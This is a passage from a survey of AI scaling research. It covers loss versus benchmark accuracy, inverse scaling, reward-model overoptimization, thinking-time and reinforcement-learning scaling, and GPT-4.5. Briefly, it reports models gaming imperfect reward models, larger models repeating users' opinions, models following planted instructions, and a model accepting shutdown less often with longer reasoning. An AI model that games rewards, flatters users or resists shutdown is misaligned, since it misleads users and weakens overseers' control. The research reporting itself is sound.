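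Lourie and colleagues also found that the text used to measure loss can change how models trained on different data compare. They compared models trained on C4, the collection of web pages that Apple's researchers also used, with models trained on another collection, RedPajama. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a short passage, the two groups followed the same curve when the researchers measured loss on C4. When they measured it on code, the C4 models seemed far better for a given loss. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, changing the text used to measure loss reversed which group did better.

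*Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, a later study by some of the same researchers, tested how much average loss leaves out about task accuracy. It fitted S-shaped curves from loss to accuracy on 66 tasks and gave the curves the true future loss, so any error had to come from converting loss to accuracy. The curves were off by 3.56 percentage points on average. A neural network given the probabilities of individual tokens and the model's scores from the first fifth of its training was off by 1.99. The curves' error was about four times as large on model families unlike those used for fitting as on repeat runs of a familiar training recipe.

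One version of the network used only a model's early scores, with no information about loss. It beat the S-shaped curves on nine of the ten benchmarks for which the researchers list results. The network had an advantage, because the curves did not use that particular model's earlier scores. Still, a model's early scores were usually a better guide to its later scores than its exact future loss was.

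*Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta and New York University, assumes a much tighter connection and does not set out to prove it. It relies on a 2025 result by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that models with the same loss have the same capabilities, provided they learned from the same data. According to the 2026 study's summary of that result, this holds even when the models differ in size, training settings, network design or how they split text into tokens.

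The two results are compatible. Suppose that, for one collection of training text, every model with a loss of 2.5 nats scores 25% on some test and every model with a loss of 2.3 scores 60%. Loss then determines the score exactly. But if all models with losses between 3.0 and 2.5 also score 25%, someone who has trained only those models cannot tell from their scores that a rise will follow. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that models trained on the same data share a curve, while the 39% figure concerns whether researchers can extrapolate that curve.

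The condition that the data stay fixed is also hard to meet, because developers change their training text between model generations. Each change can produce a new curve, as Apple's researchers saw with their models trained on C4.

Zhang and colleagues related benchmark scores directly to pretraining compute, without using loss, for models from many developers. They fitted ceilings meant to lie above 98% of models' scores. On four of their six benchmarks, a ceiling fitted to one period's models remained accurate for the next period's, with the share of models below it within 2 percentage points of 98%. The models used to check the ceilings all came from July 2024 to March 2025, so the results don't show whether a ceiling stays accurate for years. Among models with only pretraining, one trained with more compute often scored lower than one trained with less. Across different companies' training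 recipes, compute therefore predicted the highest attainable score better than it predicted a particular model's score.

### One recipe, chosen tasks

The GPT-3 and Gopher studies are good evidence that, within one training recipe, models with lower loss score higher on most tasks. DeepMind's comparison of Gopher with Chinchilla, which used about the same compute, also links lower loss to higher scores. But within a single model family, size and compute increase as loss falls, so comparisons within a family can't separate their effects on scores. Wei and colleagues had a similar problem when they plotted Gopher's and Chinchilla's MMLU scores against a measure of loss on Wikipedia articles. The graph looked much like the one against compute because loss and compute happened to be closely correlated in those models, and the researchers warned that this correlation might not last.

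The companies also chose the tasks. Many came from outside benchmarks, such as MMLU and the crowd-sourced BIG-bench, but OpenAI wrote its own arithmetic and word-scrambling tests. DeepMind selected tasks that could be scored from the probabilities a model gave to supplied text. This made it practical to run 152 tasks, but it excluded work in which a model has to produce something long, find missing information or recover from its own mistakes. A different selection could have given a very different proportion from DeepMind's 79 of 152.

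Leaked test questions could exaggerate the benefit of size, because larger models memorize more of their training text. OpenAI tried to remove test material from GPT-3's training data, but a bug left some of it in, and retraining the model would have cost too much. Most results hardly changed when the team rescored the models on questions it was confident were clean. It marked two benchmarks as suspect, including PIQA, where the score fell by 3 points. A model 25 times smaller showed a similar drop, which suggests that the clean questions were simply harder.

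Brown and colleagues expected that scaling up pure prediction would eventually hit limits, so the trend in their graphs would not continue indefinitely. They wrote that training does not distinguish more important predictions from less important ones, and that a useful assistant may be better thought of as pursuing a goal than as predicting text. They proposed adding other methods, including learning from human judgments and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for what it does.

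## Results where more scale did not help

Several studies by company researchers found that better prediction, a larger model or more computation sometimes left a useful skill unchanged or made it worse. Most of these results concern how loss relates to benchmark scores.

### Gains that stop at the training task

In *Scale Efficiently* (September 2021), Tay, Dehghani and colleagues at Google and DeepMind compared how well language models predict text with how well they perform after fine-tuning, which is further training on particular tasks. They trained more than 200 model designs with 5 million to 30 billion parameters and fine-tuned them on 17 tests of language understanding.

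Kaplan and colleagues had found that a model's shape hardly affects its loss. The new study confirmed this for pretraining, but found that shape mattered a lot after fine-tuning. A model with 12 very wide layers predicted text better than one with 32 narrower layers, but scored 1.4 to 3.4 points lower on all three groups of tasks.

Tay and colleagues focused on choices between models of similar size, where the model with the lower loss can be the worse one. Developers face these choices far more often than choices between a very large model and a tiny one. They did not dispute that a very large model will beat a tiny one. They also found that the best way to enlarge a small model could be a poor way to enlarge a big one. To address these problems, they built deeper, narrower models. One had half the parameters of a widely used Google model, matched its performance and trained 40% faster.

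A month later, a Google team with some of the same members published a much larger study of image recognition, *Exploring the Limits of Large Scale Pre-training* (Abnar, Dehghani and colleagues, 2021). It collected more than 4,800 experiments on models with 10 million to 10 billion parameters. The models had first learned to classify images from a huge collection such as Google's JFT, which has 303 million images in 18,000 categories. The team then tested them on more than 20 other tasks, usually after showing them only a few examples per category. Different researchers had trained most of the models for other purposes, so they could not have chosen the settings to suit this analysis.

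As accuracy on the original task rose, accuracy on most of the new tasks levelled off well below 100%. The team fitted this formula:

new-task error = k × (original-task error)^α + floor

Suppose k is 0.5, α is 1 and the floor is 15%. Halving the original-task error from 40% to 20% lowers the new-task error from 35% to 25%. A model that made no mistakes on the original task would still have a 15% error on the new one.

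The floor moved when Abnar and colleagues changed the pretraining images or the number of examples, so ambiguous photographs, which could also produce a floor, were not the main cause here. They concluded that pretraining had not taught the models the fine details that some tasks depend on. For images of bowel tissue, they got better results by using the output of the fifth or sixth layer and ignoring the later layers.

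Henighan and colleagues had reported the opposite a year earlier. ImageNet errors kept falling after prediction loss had seemed to flatten. The two studies don't contradict each other, because they used different training tasks, but in both cases the pretraining score alone would have led to the wrong conclusion. *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022) reports that larger language models kept improving at other tasks although their pretraining loss stayed the same, on text from sources whose true probabilities were known.

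Still, within the Google image study, performance on the original task predicted performance on the new ones well. When the team separately increased the model size, dataset size or training time, the results moved along the same curve. Scaling improved results as usual until the curve flattened, at a level that depended on how well the training images suited the new task.

### Learning popular falsehoods

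A language model lowers its loss by predicting what people write, including their mistakes. In *TruthfulQA* (2021), Lin, Hilton and Evans tested how this affects truthfulness. Hilton worked at OpenAI and the other two at Oxford. The three wrote 817 questions that some people answer falsely because of a common misconception. The subjects include health, law and conspiracy theories.

One question is what happens if you smash a mirror. A 350-million-parameter GPT-3 model answered "You smash a mirror", which is true but useless. The full-size GPT-3 answered that you will have seven years of bad luck. If web pages that mention broken mirrors often mention bad luck, the second answer is a good prediction of such text, and training rewards it.

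The largest models were generally the least truthful. In GPT-Neo/J, a family of openly released models, the largest was 17% less truthful than a model one-sixtieth its size. The best performer, the full GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthful answers, answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for a person with internet access.

The way the team made the test could have exaggerated this trend. To choose just over half of the questions, the team tried candidates on the full GPT-3 and dropped those it consistently answered correctly, which biased the test against that model. But they did not filter the questions using GPT-Neo/J, and the larger models in that family also did worse than the smaller ones.

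The scoring also favored small models, because it counted evasive or irrelevant answers as truthful. The team therefore ran a multiple-choice version, in which a model cannot avoid the question. In this version, the GPT-Neo/J model with 6 billion parameters was 12% less truthful than the one with 125 million. The team also changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia. Larger models did better on these questions, so the wording of the original questions probably did not cause their false answers.

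Lin and colleagues doubted that making GPT-3 five times larger would improve its score much. They recommended combining scale with other methods, such as fine-tuning on truthful examples or on human judgments. Larger models gave more informative answers, so training them to be truthful as well would help more. In 2022, Anthropic researchers led by Ethan Perez described a related problem, that larger models were more likely to repeat users' stated opinions back to them.

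### Too much optimization

When developers train a language model on human judgments, people cannot rate every answer, so developers first train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which one they would prefer. The language model then learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. But the reward model does not match human judgment perfectly. If it slightly overrates long answers, for example, the language model can score higher by padding its answers.

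In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect at OpenAI. Because human ratings are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters and called its scores the "gold" reward. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Finally, they optimized language models against the smaller reward models and tracked how the gold reward changed.

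The gold reward first rose and then fell, while the score from the smaller reward model kept rising. The researchers expressed this in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the optimized model's probabilities have moved from the original's. In one method, called best-of-n, the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks its favorite. The gold reward R then follows

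R = d × (α − β × d)

For reinforcement learning, the formula is

R = d × (α − β × log d)

In both, α describes the initial benefit and β how quickly overoptimization sets in. With best-of-n, the gold reward peaks when d = α/(2β). The distance depends only on the number of answers, because the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. With invented values of 1 for α and 0.25 for β, the results would be:

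| Answers to choose from | Distance d | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.2 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 2.0 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.4 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.2 | 0.66 |

In this example, choosing from 60,000 answers gives a worse result than choosing from 10, at 6,000 times the cost.

The team chose its best-of-n formula using experiments with up to 1,000 answers before trying 60,000. The team called the result a true advance prediction and reported that its formulas predict accurately.

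Further optimization caused the harm in this experiment, and larger reward models partly countered it by allowing a higher peak reward. More labeled comparisons also raised the peak once there were about 2,000 of them. A larger language model gained less from optimization, but its reward peaked at almost the same distance. Developers can therefore use the study to estimate how far they can safely optimize, provided that real people behave enough like the gold reward model.

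Later researchers found a similar rise and fall in methods that learn from human preferences without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement-learning formula to these methods, using GPT-4's preferences as the true reward. The formula fitted well, but a parabola in d fitted about equally well, so the result supports the hump shape more than the exact equation. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that the OpenAI study never found an explicit law for the number of comparisons, which a developer would need when deciding how many human ratings to buy.

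### The Inverse Scaling Prize

By 2022, researchers had found a few tasks, such as TruthfulQA, on which larger models did worse. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes a public contest to find more. Entrants submitted sets of at least 300 questions, with evidence that larger GPT-3 models did worse on them. Anthropic and DeepMind supplied results from private models, so that a task could not win just because of a quirk of GPT-3.

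The contest offered a grand prize of $100,000, five second prizes of $20,000 and ten third prizes of $5,000. The organizers received 99 submissions and awarded eleven third prizes, one more than planned, but no grand or second prizes. They had wanted strong evidence that a failure would matter in the real world, and no entry provided it. Because entrants were looking for failures, the number of winners doesn't indicate how common inverse scaling is on ordinary tasks.

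Most of the winning tasks are easy for people. One redefines a familiar symbol, for example by setting π to 462, and larger models tend to keep using the usual meaning. In another, the model must round a number to two significant figures, but some larger models consistently round to two decimal places.

Hindsight Neglect, another winner, asks whether someone was right to take a bet. Its prompt contains ten solved examples followed by a new case. In one version, David has a 94% chance of losing $50 and a 6% chance of winning $5. He plays and wins $5. His expected result was

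0.94 × (−$50) + 0.06 × $5 = −$46.70

so he made a bad decision and got lucky, and the right answer is "no". But in all ten solved examples, the people who took good bets won and those who took bad bets lost. A model could therefore answer all ten correctly by checking only whether the person won. Applied to David, that shortcut gives "yes".

Small models answered roughly at random and scored about 50%. Beyond roughly 10^22 training operations, scores began to fall below that. The models had become good enough at finding patterns in a prompt to pick up the shortcut, but not to distinguish it from the correct rule.

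In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022), Wei, Kim and colleagues at Google ran the contest's eleven winning tasks on PaLM models with up to 540 billion parameters. The largest was trained with about five times as much compute as any model in the contest. Scores still fell steadily with scale on only four tasks. On six, including Hindsight Neglect, they fell and then recovered, and on one they rose throughout. TruthfulQA had shown a similar U-shape in an earlier collection of tests.

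The Google team suggested that each task contains an easier distractor task, like checking whether David won. In their explanation, small models can do neither task, medium-sized models do the distractor, and large models can ignore it and do the real task. The team did not test this explanation directly, but it fits their finding that adding one solved example to the prompt made the four remaining curves flat or U-shaped.

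On several U-shaped tasks, where performance fell and then recovered as models grew, the largest PaLM model still did no better than the smallest. Its accuracy on questions containing "not" was close to chance.

GPT-4 also did well on Hindsight Neglect, which OpenAI presented as a reversal of the earlier decline. But McKenzie and colleagues could not tell whether the version OpenAI tested had already been trained on human feedback, so scale may not be the only reason for the improvement. They also give an example in which GPT-4 failed another of the contest's tasks by correcting a typing error in a sentence it was asked to repeat. On a task about ignoring planted instructions, scores improved with scale at first and then got worse. Larger models can therefore reverse a trend seen in small ones, whether scores were rising or falling.

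Later open models still show some of this problem. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) identified 115 benchmark problems on which larger models did worse than smaller ones, in model families of up to 405 billion parameters. These problems made up 4% to 11% of each benchmark. A search like this will always find some problems that larger models got wrong by chance, which makes the effect look larger than it is. But the same pattern appeared in four model families, so chance is less likely to explain all of it.

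### Longer reasoning, worse answers

Recent models can also use more computation while answering by first writing out a long chain of reasoning, which usually helps. Gema, Hägele and colleagues looked for tasks on which longer reasoning hurts performance in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025). Several of the researchers worked at Anthropic or belonged to its fellowship program.

Some test questions were trivial but contained distractions. For example, a model might be told that you have an apple and an orange, given irrelevant probabilities, and asked how many fruits you have. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right when it answered with little or no reasoning. With longer reasoning, its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90%, and to about 80% when the distractions were computer code. OpenAI's o3 was less affected on the number puzzles, but it made mistakes when a simple question resembled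 a famous paradox.

In another task, models predicted students' grades from details of their daily lives. Hours of study predicted grades best, with a correlation of 0.73. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its predictions relied less on study and more on sleep and stress. Showing the model examples of other students and their grades largely corrected this.

The researchers either asked for a given length of reasoning or let the model choose the length and compared its shorter and longer attempts at the same question. The largest drop in accuracy, from 70% to 30% for DeepSeek's R1 model on the counting questions, appeared only when the model chose the length. In that case, longer reasoning may be a sign that the model was already confused. Claude Opus 4's drops on the counting questions are better evidence that longer reasoning caused the errors, because they also appeared when the researchers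 asked for a given length.

"Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute" also used safety questions from Perez's 2022 study. With longer reasoning, the share of answers in which Claude Sonnet 4 accepted being switched off fell from 60% to 47%, while o3's share rose slightly, from 72% to 76%. Most of the other safety tests showed no clear trend.

Gema and colleagues had to build new tasks to find cases where longer reasoning lowered accuracy. Accuracy stayed high on standard arithmetic benchmarks and declined little on the Inverse Scaling Prize tasks. The researchers still consider longer reasoning a promising way to improve models. Models can also reason without writing it down, and in November 2026, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI reported that this ability closely tracks improvements in pretraining.

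### Orion and GPT-4.5

All of these studies examined finished models or ran experiments designed for the purpose. None is a developer's account of a flagship training run that missed its forecast, which would test the scaling laws much more directly. The best-known candidate for such a run is the one that produced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI called Orion internally and released in February 2025. The evidence about it comes from journalists and company statements.

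In November 2024, The Information reported that GPT models were improving more slowly. Its sources said that the step from GPT-4 to Orion was smaller than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and that Orion was not consistently better at programming, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new "Orion" model reportedly shows small gains over GPT-4*. Bloomberg reported the same month that Orion had fallen short of OpenAI's expectations, according to MacRumors' *AI Companies Reportedly Struggling to Improve Latest Models* (2024).

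NDTV's *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are struggling to build more advanced AI*, which carries Bloomberg's reporting, says that a coming version of Google's Gemini also fell below internal expectations and that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Opus was late. Two people attributed the weak performance of OpenAI's Orion at programming partly to a shortage of code to train on.

After the release, *OpenAI launches long-awaited GPT-4.5* (Kahn, 2025) quoted two former employees as saying that OpenAI had originally intended Orion to be GPT-5, but that it never showed the expected leap in performance. OpenAI at first wrote in its technical paper that GPT-4.5 was "not a frontier model", then deleted the line within hours.

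OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, gave a very different account in The Decoder's *GPT 4.5 is "proof that we can continue the scaling paradigm"*. He said that the company projects each model's performance from all its earlier ones, and that the new model matched what it expected from a GPT-4.5. He also called stopping and restarting a training run a normal part of development. But if the former employees are right, OpenAI chose the name after seeing the results, so matching the expectations for that name is a weak test.

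The company's announcement, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025), compares the model with the older GPT-4o and with o3-mini, a model trained to reason before answering:

| Benchmark | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (science) | 53.6% | 71.4% | 79.7% |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 36.7% | 87.3% |
| MMMLU (exam questions in many languages) | 81.5% | 85.1% | 81.1% |
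| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 30.7% | 38.0% | 61.0% |

GPT-4.5 improved on GPT-4o in every row of the table, so it is hard to call the run a failure. But the gain in programming was modest, and o3-mini did far better than GPT-4.5 at both mathematics and programming. Kahn reports that GPT-4.5 cost 15 to 30 times as much to use as GPT-4o. A customer could reasonably find the model disappointing even if it met every technical forecast.

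None of this shows that loss departed from the predicted curve. The scaling laws had predicted diminishing returns from the start, so the statement in Axios' *OpenAI debuts GPT-4.5, its biggest model yet* (2025) that pretraining had "begun to offer diminishing returns" is consistent with them. Staff who expected another leap like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 could have been wrong about how much a small fall in loss would improve the model, even if the forecast of the loss itself was accurate. A shortage of code is a different problem, because the formulas assume that a developer can find enough suitable text.

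*GPT 4.5*, a set of notes on a discussion among the model's developers at OpenAI, quotes one of them crediting the model's common sense and grasp of nuance to a few extra bits of test loss, which suggests that the loss did improve. The notes also include a remark that performance was far below prediction early in training. This seems to refer to the speed of the run, since the speaker goes on to describe the estimated finishing date moving closer. OpenAI's announcement gives neither a predicted loss nor a measured one. Readers would need both to check whether the loss followed the predicted curve, as they partly can for GPT-4.

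The reported slowdown did not last. By late 2026, AI systems were solving famous open problems in mathematics and often completing software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. That progress makes it look very unlikely that AI had reached a general limit in 2024. It doesn't show whether Orion met its forecast, because developers had by then added a lot of training in reasoning.

### Limits of scale alone

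Most of the researchers who reported these negative results treated them as problems to fix while scaling continued, and proposed deeper networks, truthful training examples, larger reward models and clearer prompts. They generally did not dispute that more compute lowers loss, and McKenzie and colleagues define inverse scaling as performance on a task getting worse while training loss improves. Loss leveled off in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, but the larger models there still improved at other tasks. Kaplan and colleagues challenged the link between compute and loss more directly by predicting that their own curves would eventually conflict.

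Two of the studies challenge the stronger claim that more computation by itself brings general improvement. Abnar and colleagues argue that scaling does not produce one model that suits every task, and McKenzie and colleagues conclude that scale alone may not lead to progress on some tasks. PaLM's recovery on six of the contest's tasks weakens that conclusion, but its performance still got worse on four others.

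The remedies also make forecasting harder, because scaling laws do not predict which popular falsehoods or misleading shortcuts a larger model will pick up, or how long researchers will need to correct them. Anyone who predicts useful abilities from compute is therefore also predicting that researchers will keep finding and fixing these problems in time.

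## Scaling studies of reinforcement learning and thinking time

Since 2024, much of the progress in language models has come from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts at a task, and from test-time compute, which a model uses mostly to reason before it answers. Pretraining curves don't account for the compute used in either.

Researchers who study reinforcement learning and thinking time usually plot task scores directly against compute, rather than relating compute to loss and then loss to scores. These scores may be closer than loss to what people want from a model, but they are harder to extrapolate.

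### Rewards have no natural scale

OpenAI researchers ran into this difficulty with video games. In StarPilot, a shooting game, an agent earns one point for each enemy it destroys and ten for reaching the end of the level. The agent needs some skill at aiming and dodging to average 5 or 10 points, but not much more to average 15 or 20. This scoring system makes the average score climb unevenly with training.

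Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, replaced the score with a measure they called intrinsic performance: the least compute with which any model in a family reaches that score. If the cheapest way to average 15 points takes 10^15 operations, then every agent that averages 15 points has an intrinsic performance of 10^15. The best results at each level of compute now form a straight line by definition. The researchers could then test how intrinsic performance I depends on the number of parameters N and of interactions with the game E:

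I^(−β) = (N_c / N)^(α_N) + (E_c / E)^(α_E)

The other symbols are positive constants. Once the team excluded the early part of training, the formula fitted results from three games in the Procgen collection, a one-on-one version of the strategy game Dota 2, and a simple task of recognizing handwritten digits.

Intrinsic performance cannot forecast a score. The only way to find out how many points an agent would score with a hundred times the compute is to train one with that much. The team found smoother measures for two games, such as the ratio of failures to successes in one where the agent either gets a coin or doesn't, but it had no general method for finding them.

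Hilton and colleagues also discussed what their results mean for a 2020 framework by Ajeya Cotra for forecasting transformative AI. The framework estimates the size of a transformative model from the human brain, then uses scaling laws to estimate the compute needed to train it. They found that this compute depends heavily on the task. A model of a given size needed about 2,000 times as much training on Dota 2 as on the digit task. One likely reason is the delay between an action and its reward. When the team lengthened this delay in the digit task, the amount of experience needed grew roughly linearly. A job whose results take months to appear could therefore require a very large amount of experience to learn this way. The study did not test Cotra's assumption that a model of roughly the brain's size would be transformative.

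In October 2026, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a measure that does allow forecasts in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*. They ran every agent on the same 1,024 versions of a game, counted the higher scorer on each version as the winner, and converted the wins into Elo ratings, the system used to rate chess players. In StarPilot, each tenfold increase in compute added about 241 points, enough for an agent to win about 80% of comparisons with one trained on a tenth of the compute. In Craftax, a game of exploration and combat, it added 224 points.

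The team fitted these lines to runs of up to 10^17 operations and then trained agents with a hundred times as much compute. The forecasts were about 80 Elo points too high in both games, so an agent as good as predicted would have beaten the real one about 61% of the time. That is decent for a hundredfold extrapolation. The team's earlier attempt to forecast the raw Craftax score had a huge error over only a tenfold increase. But Elo ratings only compare agents with each other, so a user can't tell from them whether an agent is good enough for a particular purpose.

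Zheng and colleagues also doubt that one scaling law covers every environment. In Craftax, a larger model was ahead of a smaller one at 10^14 operations, behind at 3 × 10^14 and ahead again at 10^15. They attribute the reversal at 3 × 10^14 to agents giving up fighting as they learned to find the dungeon. Exchanging one skill for another needs no extra capacity, and the smaller model could practice more for the same compute.

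### The o1 charts

OpenAI made this kind of scaling famous with o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI's announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (September 2024), plots accuracy on AIME, a mathematics contest for strong American high-school students, in two charts, one against the compute used for reinforcement learning and the other against the compute used while answering. In both charts, the points rise in a nearly straight line, with compute on a logarithmic axis.

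Neither compute axis has numbers. Readers can see that accuracy rose, but not how many operations a given score took or how much money it cost. OpenAI gives no formula and no forecast made beforehand. The meaning of the training axis is also unclear. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* argues that the training axis on a related chart cannot show total compute, because that would mean OpenAI had trained many versions of o1 with most of their pretraining missing.

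The scores are easier to check, because anyone with access to a released model can test it on the contest problems. OpenAI reports that o1 solved 74% of the 2024 problems with one attempt each, 83% by taking the most common answer among 64 attempts, and 93% when a learned scoring function ranked 1,000 attempts. Its predecessor GPT-4o solved 9% with one attempt. These results are strong evidence that the new training worked, but not that any particular scaling formula holds.

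In Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart*, Ord objects to both these charts and OpenAI's 2020 graphs because a logarithmic axis hides how steeply the required compute rises. The line must also flatten eventually, because accuracy cannot exceed 100%.

### A curve with a ceiling

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, published much more of what a reader would need. The researchers came from Meta, several universities and a startup, and much of the work took place at Meta. They spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours, a GPU-hour being one hour on one of the processors used to train AI, and fitted a sigmoid to each training run:

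R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R(C) is the share of attempts that succeed after C units of reinforcement-learning compute, and R₀ is the share before it. A is the ceiling that the run approaches. The other two constants describe efficiency: C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B determines how steep the rise is. With an invented starting rate of 20%, a ceiling of 60% and a midpoint of 10,000 GPU-hours, the curve gives these success rates:

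| GPU-hours | B = 1 | B = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 28% | 22% |
| 10,000 | 40% | 40% |
| 40,000 | 52% | 58% |
| 160,000 | 58% | 60% |

The team tested the curve on 1,000 mathematics problems held out of the training set, with 16 attempts at each. In the largest run, it fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of training an 8-billion-parameter model and extrapolated to 100,000. The later results followed the forecast closely.

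Such a forecast helps a developer decide whether to continue an expensive run, but it is much easier than OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4, which covered a ten-thousandfold increase in compute. Here compute only doubled, and the forecast covered the second half of the same run, with the same model and training problems. A nearly flat curve also makes forecasting easier, as with Llama 3's science questions. In the example above, the last fourfold increase adds at most 6 points.

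The comparison of training methods is more informative. Using more precise numbers in the model's last layer raised the estimated ceiling from 52% to 61%, which is more than the margin of error of about 2 points that repeated runs suggested. Some methods that were ahead at first had lower ceilings. The curve therefore describes a particular training recipe, and a developer who changes the recipe has to fit a new curve.

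Pretraining matters too. A larger model, Llama 4 Scout, overtook the 8-billion-parameter model's results with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute.

Khatri and colleagues left open how well such gains carry over to other tests. Their main models improved steadily on AIME problems. But when the model saw fewer problems at each training step, its scores on outside benchmarks stalled while its success rate on the held-back problems kept rising. The fitted curve alone would not have shown the stall.

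### Ord on the returns to reinforcement learning

*How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (Ord, 2025) argues that the returns to reinforcement-learning compute are very poor. Ord read the slopes off a later version of the o1 charts, which marks relative compute and shows a hundredfold increase on each axis. Over that range, more thinking raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%, while more reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Each tenfold increase in reinforcement-learning compute therefore adds about half as much accuracy as a tenfold increase in thinking, so the same gain takes twice as many tenfold increases. Ord concludes that reinforcement-learning compute has to grow 10,000-fold to match a hundredfold increase in thinking.

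His own readings give somewhat smaller but still very large multiples. If a hundredfold increase in compute adds 33 points, a 60-point gain takes about 4,000 times the compute. On a later OpenAI chart that covers the training of both o1 and o3, accuracy rises from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase, so the same 60-point gain takes about 7,000 times the compute.

Ord then compares this with pretraining, where each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times the compute of the one before. Earlier researchers had estimated that a hundredfold increase in training is equivalent to about a thousandfold increase in thinking. Ord again doubles the number of tenfold increases, from three to six, and estimates that one more step of that size would take a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning.

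Ord argues that the gains have nevertheless been cheap so far because reinforcement learning started as a small share of training compute. If it uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, increasing it tenfold adds only about 9% to the total. Once the two are equal, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. A chart from xAI suggested that its Grok 4 model had reached parity by July 2025. Ord expected perhaps another jump or two before scaling reinforcement learning became too expensive. After that, most further gains would have to come from longer thinking, which costs money every time someone uses the model.

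A companion essay, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, suggests a reason for the poor returns. In pretraining, a model can learn from every token, gaining up to 16 bits of information per token early on. In reinforcement learning, the model may have to write 10,000 tokens of reasoning before it receives a verdict of right or wrong, which contains at most one bit.

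The main reply is Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026). Epoch AI accepts that longer thinking is often the more efficient choice for problems a model can already solve, and that solving harder ones tends to require longer outputs. But it considers the data limited, because Ord's slopes come from a few points on charts with no numbers on the axes. Better methods can also make the slope steeper. Epoch AI cites the sigmoid study, in which the best recipe had more than twice the slope of a common older one, though the study used far less compute than OpenAI did.

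This objection weakens Ord's estimate considerably. Doubling the slope halves the number of tenfold increases needed, so his factor of 10,000 would become 100. An estimate that changes so much with the training recipe should not be treated as a fixed property of reinforcement learning. OpenAI also had little reason to economize while this training was a small part of its costs. But Ord's point about the small starting base does not depend on the exact slope. A developer can get cheap tenfold increases only while reinforcement learning is a small share of the total.

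Epoch AI also argues that the cost of thinking falls quickly. Scoring about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, took 43 million output tokens in April 2025 and about 5 million that December. The cost fell only about threefold because the newer tokens were more expensive. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a given level of ability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. It cautions that small models trained to imitate large ones may look better on benchmarks than they are. Falling costs make today's abilities affordable, but they don't refute the claim that the next improvement will require a large increase in compute.

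### Agents that work for twelve hours

*EdgeBench* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which ByteDance published in July 2026, examines what happens when an AI agent works on one task for half a day. It includes 134 tasks in science, software, optimization, mathematics, games and professional work. Human experts spent an average of 57 hours on a task. Five models attempted each task three times, and the study covers roughly 38,000 hours of work in all.

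The agents can run their own tests and submit drafts to a hidden judge, which returns a score or comments. ByteDance calls their improvement learning, but the model's parameters do not change. What accumulates is files, notes and feedback, so this is a study of test-time compute, measured in hours instead of operations. For the average score after t hours, the team fitted

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid / t)^β)

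This is the curve from the reinforcement-learning study with a starting score of zero. It explained 99.8% of the variation in the average scores. This is weaker evidence for the curve than it seems, because each score is the best so far and cannot fall, and averaging 134 such curves would smooth out nearly any pattern. On single tasks, scores often stayed flat for hours and then jumped. Three other S-shaped formulas fitted almost as well, with typical errors of 0.40 points, against 0.39 for this one. The data therefore show that gains slow down, but not which formula describes the slowdown.

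The team also fitted the curve to the first 6.5 hours and used it to predict later scores to within about a point. But the average for DeepSeek's model rose only from 29.0 after six hours to 31.0 after twelve, so a forecast of no change would have been off by 2 points at most.

A separate experiment gives better evidence that agents build on their earlier work rather than just benefiting from more attempts. On 17 tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 43.0 in one continuous twelve-hour run, but only 36.1 when the team divided the same time into six fresh starts and kept the best result.

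*EdgeBench* also compares models released at different times, using 18 tasks on which their first attempts scored about the same. Over two hours of work, a model OpenAI released in April 2026 improved about eight times as much as one it released in September 2025. ByteDance estimates that the speed of improvement doubles about every three months. This is not a scaling law in compute, because the models differed in many ways and their developers had not disclosed how much compute went into each.

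### Work without an answer key

Most of the tasks used to produce these curves have answers that a program can check. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes contest problems as an ideal test because they are "objectively gradable". The checking program supplies the reward during training and can also pick out successful attempts afterwards.

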